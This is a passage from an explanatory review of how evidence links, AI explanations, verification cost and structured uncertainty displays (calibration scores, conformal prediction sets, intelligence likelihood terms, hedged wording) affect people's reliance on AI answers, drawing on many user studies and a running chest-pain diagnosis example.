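Links work best when the whole answer depends on one fact that is easy to look up. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant at first accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Across the study, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases after ChatGPT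 had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources.

A diagnosis seldom depends on one fact. The AI may correctly report that the man is 58, that his pain came on suddenly and that his heart tracing is abnormal, and cite a source that supports each claim. But these findings are also compatible with a tear in the aorta. The error is in inferring the diagnosis from the findings, and checking any single source won't reveal it.

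### Whether operators open the source

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one for each of the four questions that had sources. Overall, participants opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where they could. The rate was 64% in the think-aloud study, but those participants knew a researcher was watching.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Opening a source may not have caused this 13-point difference, because the researchers randomised whether sources appeared but not whether participants opened them. People who open sources may be more careful, or may already doubt the answer, and either could make them more accurate whatever the source contains. Participants who opened sources also rated Theta's justifications lower, but we can't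 tell whether they formed that opinion before or after opening a source.

Links seem to have some effect even when nobody opens them. Across answers with and without explanations, participants resisted 19.5% of Theta's wrong answers when there were no sources and about 27% when there were. They opened a source for only a quarter of the wrong answers that came with sources. If opening sources accounted for the whole gain of 8 points, it must have added about 32 points in the cases where it happened. The people who opened sources would then have been right only 5% of the time without them, which is implausibly low. Some participants may have learned something from the web addresses alone, or thought harder because the links reminded them that they could check.

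A link can also mislead people who don't open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and carried zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations that a search engine had found for that answer, while others got citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds of citation raised trust, though random ones raised it less than valid ones. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

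Participants checked citations on 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Some of these checks may have involved only hovering over a citation number to see the web address. Checking was associated with lower trust, which fits the researchers' theory that people monitor what they distrust, but people may also have lost trust because of what they found.

Ding and colleagues measured trust rather than reliance, so their experiment doesn't show that random citations made anyone act on a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of those answers were still wrong. Since these sources were good, worse ones might well increase overreliance.

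People open evidence far more often when they can do so without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checking dashboard that showed a claim, an AI's verdict on it and two boxes. Clicking a box revealed, on the same page, a document the AI had used. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims, with up to five minutes per claim, and decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

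Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure isn't comparable to the 68% to 83% in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because Warren and colleagues' participants could reject a verdict without offering another. They could choose "do more research", which is easy when someone else will do it, and they chose it for more than a quarter of the right verdicts. Every participant had access to the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the documents helped. The experiment is good evidence that people open nearby sources, at least when checking claims is the whole task.

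The layout of evidence links may matter too. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) assigned 372 people to four ways of showing a chatbot's sources: a collapsed list, cards that appeared on hovering, a list at the foot of each answer, and a sidebar that aligned each source with its citation. Hover cards made it easy to check sources without interrupting the work. As answers became more crowded with citations, people with the sidebar scored higher than the rest on an automated assessment of critical thinking. Participants were writing short essays and had to cite at least four sources. The researchers planted no errors in the answers, so the higher scores may not mean that the sidebar helps people catch wrong ones.

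### Verification cost

Leaving a source unopened can be a reasonable decision. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that when people decide whether to accept an AI's answer, check it or do the task themselves, they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, an explanation gives them no new reason to check. The researchers think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one of them, reading the AI's explanation of a passage took about as much effort as reading the passage.

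They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI that proposed an exit and was sometimes wrong. Mazes suit this purpose because a researcher can make the task harder without making the explanation harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the main results:

- Written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them was as much work as solving the maze.
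- Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance when the drawing made it obvious that the route went through a wall. The reduction was largest for the hardest mazes, and larger still when the line changed colour at the wall.
- On easy mazes even the drawn routes made no difference, since people could solve the maze just as easily themselves.
- Bonuses for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

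In short, explanations helped only when they made checking cheaper than doing the task.

A simplified formula captures the choice between accepting an answer and checking it. Checking pays when

p × d × L > C

where p is the probability that the AI is wrong, d is the probability that checking catches the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and C is the verification cost. Suppose the AI is wrong once in 50 answers and checking catches 80% of its errors. If it takes three minutes to open a guideline and find the passage, checking pays only when a wrong decision costs more than about three hours of the operator's time. If the passage appears beside the claim and takes five seconds to read, the threshold falls to about five minutes.

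The harm from a missed aortic tear is far above either threshold, so the physician should check. But physicians have to estimate p from experience, and one who has just seen 200 correct answers may treat p as zero. The formula also implies that people will check less as the AI improves, even if its remaining errors are just as serious. And C applies to each link, so an answer with 20 links takes 20 times as much effort to check as an answer with one, unless the doubtful claims are marked.

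The maze results probably overstate how much a typical evidence link helps people catch wrong answers, because anyone can see a line going through a wall. When an X-ray report doesn't mention the aorta, the physician has to notice the omission without any such visible sign.

### When the AI also explains itself

Most language models explain their answers by default, so operators usually divide their attention between the explanation and the evidence links. In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of participants who saw no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. A summary of the evidence is easier to read than the documents, which may be why fewer people in those groups opened them all. Seeing an explanation did not measurably increase how often participants used wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations referred to specific passages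 in documents that participants could open with one click.

Explanations without that kind of check are more worrying. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which selects and supports projects on social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, one group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

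Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports from the latest version of the paper that recommendations alone improved decisions, as judged against an independent expert panel. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection, so evaluators turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers conclude that evaluators relied on the rationales instead of checking independently. All evaluators had the proposal and could have checked the recommendation against it, but that took more effort than reading the rationale.

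In an earlier analysis by the same team, both AI groups outperformed the people who worked alone, so the extra compliance seems better established than the harm. The expert panel's judgement is also an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. The organisers still seem to have taken the risk seriously. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* mentions continuing to guard against wrongly failed proposals and describes AI rationales as not yet ready for use in feedback to applicants.

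*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) describes a large experiment on classification tasks that varied how persuasive the explanations were. It found evidence that explanations made people rely more on predictions, both right and wrong. People who saw explanations were not meaningfully more or less accurate than people who saw only the prediction, however persuasive the explanation was.

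There is at least one clear exception. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Model-written explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. People also recovered from wrong answers more often (47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%), and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

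A plausible reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question is hard, but it contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text on the screen. A GPT-4 rationale for rejecting a health project relies on judgements about the world that a reader can't verify from the proposal alone. If so, explanations are safest when the evidence is complete and close at hand, and they would complement good evidence links. But this compares very different experiments, none of which directly varied how complete the evidence was.

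### Whether operators can judge what they read

When Theta was wrong and participants opened at least one source, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may have opened a page that lacked the relevant fact, and others may have missed the fact while skimming, but the data do not distinguish between the two.

In the same experiment, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so participants could catch the error without having to find evidence elsewhere. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that the contradictions helped, although the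 comparison rests on three questions and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random.

People also use poor cues to decide whether a source is credible. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources so that reputations would not influence participants. Participants complained about this and tried to guess the quality of a document from its format, language and, most often, use of statistics. Some treated the mere presence of numbers as a sign of a respectable source. An AI that cites precise figures from weak studies could mislead people this way without anyone intending it.

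Professional knowledge should help here, since a physician knows what a chest X-ray can and can't rule out. A study described by Digital Health Insights offers some indirect evidence. Model-written explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, so they had a better sense of when to be cautious. This helps the patient only if the physician acts on the doubt, for example by ordering another test instead of giving the drug anyway.

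### Whether the decision changes

Even experts who doubt an AI's answer do not always act on that doubt. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the source papers. The interface shows which of the answer's claims have no support and lists in red the relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. It can therefore reveal some omissions, which ordinary links cannot do.

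Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about exploring Mars. While editing, they could ask a chatbot about the papers. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary citations for the other. The measure of reliance was how much of the draft remained after editing, with 1 meaning the participant had changed nothing.

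| Average score | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The declines in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not. Participants became more wary of the AI but kept about as much of its text. People who trusted the AI more also edited less when they had ordinary citations, but not when they had PaperTrail.

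Lack of time is the most obvious explanation. Participants had about 20 minutes for each draft, the four papers were 11 to 16 pages long, and the system responded slowly. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one wrote that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered, with windows that showed only a line or two of text. PaperTrail made it easier to see that a claim lacked support, but participants still had to work out what claim should replace it.

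PaperTrail may have helped people catch more errors without changing the average reliance score, because the score counts changed words regardless of their importance. A participant who deleted one false 15-word claim from a 300-word draft would score about 0.95, close to complete reliance. Someone who rewrote half the draft for style and left the false claim in place would score about 0.5. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess whether the edits made the drafts more accurate. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect on reliance.

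Even so, the fact-checking dashboard and PaperTrail differed in how much work it took to reject an answer. Dashboard participants could reject a verdict with one click and leave the rest of the work to somebody else, and they rejected most of the wrong ones. PaperTrail's users had to write a replacement themselves, on a subject most of them did not know well. The physician's situation is closer to that of PaperTrail's users, because rejecting the diagnosis of a heart attack means thinking of an alternative, ordering a scan and delaying a treatment that would be urgent if the AI were right.

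## Structured uncertainty: what an interface can state and how it is computed

Whether a source is worth opening depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong. A structured uncertainty display shows the operator an estimate of that likelihood, using the same scale for every answer, even when the AI is confident.

A general disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives no such estimate. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Hedging in the AI's prose does vary from answer to answer, but "this may be a heart attack" doesn't state a particular probability, and a firm sentence may reflect only the AI's writing style. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) left out 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them. A physician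 reading such an answer also has no rule for interpreting the hedge.

A display can state up to four things:

- The chance that the answer is right, such as 60% for a heart attack.
- The range of plausible answers, such as "heart attack or aortic tear", or an interval if the answer is a number.
- Which claims are weakest, such as the reading of the chest X-ray.
- Why the answer is uncertain. The evidence may be thin, the sources may conflict, or the case may be unlike those on which the developers tested the system.

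The reason for the uncertainty affects what the operator should do next. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a review for the US Department of Energy, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, randomness that no further information would remove. Uncertainty about whether the man's aorta is torn is epistemic because a scan can settle it, while uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatoric.

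In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Officers had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but its transponder indicated a commercial flight. A single probability of an attack would have hidden that the evidence conflicted.

### Scoring a confidence figure

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose an AI makes ten diagnoses, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence. Four of the five at 90% are right, and two of the five at 60% are right.

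Calibration error measures the mismatch. The researcher groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. Here the gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points and each group has half the answers, so the calibration error is 15 points.

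The Brier score works on individual answers:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. The two right answers at 60% add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, so the score is 0.225. Lower is better, and an AI that stated 50% for every answer would score 0.25.

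We can compare this AI, A, with two others, B and C, that also get six of the ten cases right. B states 60% confidence in every answer. C states 95% in each right answer and 85% in each wrong one. The last column of the table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the figures don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

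| AI | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 points | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 points | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| C | 37 points | 0.291 | 1.00 |

B is perfectly calibrated, but its figures are useless for deciding which diagnoses to check. C has the worst calibration error and the worst Brier score, yet an operator who knew that its answers at 95% were always right and its answers at 85% always wrong could catch every mistake. A developer could also adjust C's figures to match this record. No such adjustment can help B, because its figures contain no information about individual answers.

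Training can produce something close to B. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly shifted between a few confidence values it used often until they matched its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers improved both measures by first fine-tuning the model on examples from the whole range of confidence, including wrong answers paired with low figures. A vendor that reports only a low calibration error therefore omits what an operator most needs to know, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

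### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. Confidence in a free-text answer is harder to compute because the model might write "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" or "MI", which splits the probability of one diagnosis across several wordings. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens also gives a long answer low confidence even if it is sound. For example, 200 tokens at 99% each come to 13%.

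Training can also make the probabilities less informative. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from up to 20 open-weight models. Many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Among models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options and kept more useful probabilities than gpt-oss and Magistral, which settled on one option early.

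Michael and colleagues ran into a further problem with written reasoning. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is very likely to follow, so its probability mostly reflects consistency with the reasoning, which may itself be wrong. The makers of many commercial models also don't provide token probabilities.

### Confidence the model states

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and needs only one answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the percentage is just more generated text, and that a model learns from its training data how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often it is right. Models do follow some human habits when they give percentages. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the percentages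 from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models.

Stated confidence is least reliable in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them larger, and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The errors were much bigger at the extremes. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The true probabilities came from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true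 figure was 92.0%. Their confidence changed too little with difficulty, so an operator relying on such figures would get too little warning on the hardest cases.

The leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) shows how large calibration errors can be. The exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, which the organisers selected because leading models had failed them. In August 2025, the best model on the leaderboard answered 25% correctly, and calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 points on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Few operators will ask questions selected for being too hard for AI, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

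More recent results are better, at least for the best models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without special knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it is a recent model from the same company as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital that switched to a cheaper model could therefore make its uncertainty display much worse without changing the interface.

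The Brier score depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence figures, and lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence for every answer would have given it 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence figures did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time. A constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208, but the volunteer scored 0.105. By this measure, the volunteer was less accurate than Gemini but better at recognising which answers were doubtful. This is only one person, but the result suggests that models still have room to improve.

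### Agreement across repeated answers

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and group the answers that mean the same thing. If seven of ten answers are "heart attack", the confidence is 70%. This avoids the problem of different wordings, although another model usually has to do the grouping.

Müller and colleagues compared this method with stated confidence and two methods based on token probabilities, and found that only agreement was well calibrated. However, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found agreement reliably calibrated only in base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this training tends to correct miscalibration, because a base model that gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right 60% of the time could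 predict its training text better by lowering that share. Later training to follow instructions, which has a different objective, broke the calibration, as did step-by-step reasoning.

These results are hard to reconcile, because Müller and colleagues tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. One of their main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if a model is consistently overconfident. They also had the models judge each answer option separately, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues let the models answer freely. Almost every product uses a tuned model, so a developer would be unwise to assume that agreement is calibrated without testing it on the product's own model and task.

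Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. More seriously, a model can make the same mistake every time. If it regularly misses aortic tears, all ten answers may be heart attack and the display will show 100%, which would discourage the physician from looking further.

### A separate trained estimator

A developer can also train a small separate model to predict whether an answer is right, using past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The inputs might be token probabilities or the main model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

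A model's activations seem to contain more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear estimator could read a well-calibrated signal of accuracy from the activations, and that this signal was almost unrelated to the one behind the model's stated confidence. Using this estimate to steer the stated figure greatly reduced its calibration error. So a model's poor confidence figures don't necessarily mean that the information is missing. However, this method requires access to the model's internals, and an estimator trained on one hospital's cases may do badly on another's.

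### Prediction sets

A physician who sees "heart attack, 60%" still doesn't know what the other 40% consists of. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which in its simplest form has five steps:

1. Choose the rate. We will use 80%.
2. Collect past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model. Suppose there are nine.
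3. Note the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in each case, and rank these from highest to lowest. Suppose they are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10.
4. Multiply the rate by the number of cases plus one, rounding up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the eighth probability, 0.20, becomes the cutoff.
5. In each new case, list every answer whose probability is at least the cutoff.

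Suppose the model gives the man with chest pain a probability of 0.60 for a heart attack, 0.23 for an aortic tear, 0.12 for a clot in the lung and 0.05 for indigestion. The 80% set is "heart attack or aortic tear". For a 90% set, the cutoff would be the ninth probability, 0.10, so the set would also include the clot.

The method works because a new case from the same source as the nine cases is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight, in which case the correct answer meets the cutoff. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, though poor probabilities make the lists longer and less useful.

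The guarantee covers the average over many cases, so it doesn't mean that this man's list has an 80% chance of containing his diagnosis. Suppose 5% of patients have an aortic tear. Sets with a 90% target could include the right diagnosis for only 40% of these patients and still meet the target, as long as they did so for about 93% of everyone else. The rate is also an average over the different collections of past cases a developer might have gathered. With only nine past cases, the true rate for the resulting cutoff could be far from 80%, so a real system would need many more.

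The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. It no longer holds if the hospital starts seeing different patients or the vendor updates the model without repeating the procedure. The procedure also needs a list of candidate answers, which an open-ended question doesn't provide. If the developer builds the list by having the model answer the same question several times, and none of the answers mentions an aortic tear, no cutoff will put it in the set.

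### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

Intelligence analysts have used structured statements of uncertainty since long before language models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the current American rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms with fixed meanings.

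| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Fixed meanings make it possible to check later whether events that analysts called "likely" happened 55% to 80% of the time.

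The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgement, such as the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. If a coin has landed heads about 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, an analyst can give heads an even chance with high confidence. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, the analyst might also say an even chance, but with low confidence. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts should also give the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, name "indicators" that would change the judgement.

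An AI display that follows this pattern might read: "A heart attack is likely. Confidence in this judgement is low because there is no scan of the aorta. A difference in blood pressure between the arms would make an aortic tear more likely." This is more useful than "60%" because it shows the physician what to check next.

It is difficult to apply in practice. A 2019 paper from the US government's National Intelligence University, made public in 2024 (NIU, 2024), criticises the directive for never defining confidence levels. Agencies adopted different criteria, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" for most products. The paper also argues that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable, because the same factors affect both. For example, an analyst cannot sensibly call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgement.

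An AI display would have the same problems unless its designers specified how to compute the confidence level. They might base it on how complete the patient's record is, whether the sources agree, and how many similar cases the developers have tested. None of the four methods above does this on its own, since each reduces everything to a single number. A designer could have the model explain its uncertainty, but that explanation would have the same weaknesses as other model-written explanations.

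### U-Lens: a display for long answers

A single confidence percentage is of little use for an answer of several paragraphs, where most claims may be right and a few wrong. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) highlights specific doubtful points in the text, which can be single words, sentences, longer passages or pairs of statements that seem to conflict. A panel beside the answer lists these points in order of priority, and the reader can raise or lower the threshold for including them. Selecting one opens a card that describes what might be wrong, what evidence would help, and what to do next, such as searching the web or asking another model.

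The ranking comes from a trained estimator. The researchers took 7,059 words, sentences and passages from 150 answers and had a language model with web search label each as supported or not. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict the label from signals such as token probabilities. A claim's priority is 1 minus its estimated probability of being supported. For statements that seem to conflict, priority depends instead on the system's confidence that the conflict is real. The estimator produces only a number, so the description on the card is a generated hypothesis about the error and may be wrong.

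Eighteen people reviewed one answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display, with five checks allowed for each. The simpler display used the same estimator to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens helped people find claims worth checking. They spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels, and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. There is no clear evidence that U-Lens helped them judge the claims they checked. Their verdicts were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

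The drawback is that marking some sentences can affect how people read the rest. One participant said of an unmarked sentence containing an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others found their reading fragmented, or felt they had to check whether the system had missed something.

U-Lens would probably raise more false alarms with a better model. The answers in the study came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers excluded answers that were nearly free of errors. If 30 of every 100 claims were wrong, a display that flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones would flag 24 wrong claims and 7 right ones. If only 2 were wrong, it would flag about 1.6 wrong claims and 9.8 right ones, so roughly six out of seven flags would be false alarms. Developers could raise the threshold for flagging to reduce false alarms, but the display would then miss more errors.

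## Whether uncertainty displays improve decisions

An uncertainty display helps only if it makes operators doubt the AI's wrong answers more than its right ones. Suppose the AI answers yes-or-no questions, and an operator who rejects its answer gives the opposite one. If the display lowers acceptance of wrong answers by w percentage points and acceptance of right answers by r points, accuracy rises when

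(1 − a) × w > a × r

where a is the share of answers the AI gets right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, w has to be more than nine times r. A display that made operators accept 10 points fewer of both kinds would prevent one error in every 100 answers and cause nine.

An uncertainty display can separate right answers from wrong ones no better than the confidence signal behind it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROC values for these signals cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers. A display that used the same cutoff on 100 answers would flag more than 60, most of them right.

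### Confidence scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that a confidence score can help people calibrate their trust in an AI without improving their decisions. The study recruited 72 people online to predict, from eight facts such as age and occupation, whether someone in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person made 40 predictions, and after each one chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated figure for how often the AI was right on similar people, in the form "N times out of 10".

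People who saw the AI's confidence figures switched to its prediction much more readily when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them switched at about the same rate whatever the confidence. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing what it was. But showing the figures didn't significantly change the accuracy of the final predictions.

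The reason seems to be that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate even when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, participants had usually made the same prediction already. Because they couldn't look anything up, their best policy was to take the AI's answer every time, which they could do without a confidence figure.

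If the operator can only choose between two answers, a confidence figure matters only when it falls below the operator's own chance of being right. A physician who sees "heart attack, 60%" and would be right half the time without the AI should still go with the AI's answer. In practice, the physician can also order a scan, and 60% may be a good reason to do so. Professionals may also know things the AI doesn't. Both could help explain why cues about likely accuracy improved physicians' scores in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, while census predictions didn't improve.

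### Hedged wording

Readers respond strongly to hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". Few people would intend a 16-point difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", so a model that picks between them for style will affect reliance by accident.

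*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on whether hedges improve decisions. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions, and everyone could search the web. In two groups, half of the AI's answers included a hedge, which was first-person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other (such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

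Participants who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges the figure was 67.9%, not significantly different from the result without hedges. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, because the AI was wrong so often.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so whether an answer had a hedge was unrelated to whether it was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to look for evidence. In the first-person group, 34.1% reported using their own web search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23.0% when it didn't. The share who said they relied on the AI's answer fell from 73.2% without a hedge to 57.4% with one.

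The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether the AI was. All the figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
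| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Part of the gain came from general wariness. People in the first-person group also caught 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while people who never saw a hedge caught 33.0%. Wariness helped here because the AI was wrong half the time.

A first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. By the inequality above, this hedge improves accuracy only on answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right. The impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points and raised it by 15.2, so its threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, but they suggest that an AI that is right 95% of the time should hedge rarely, and only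 on the answers least likely to be right.

### What readers infer from ordinary answers

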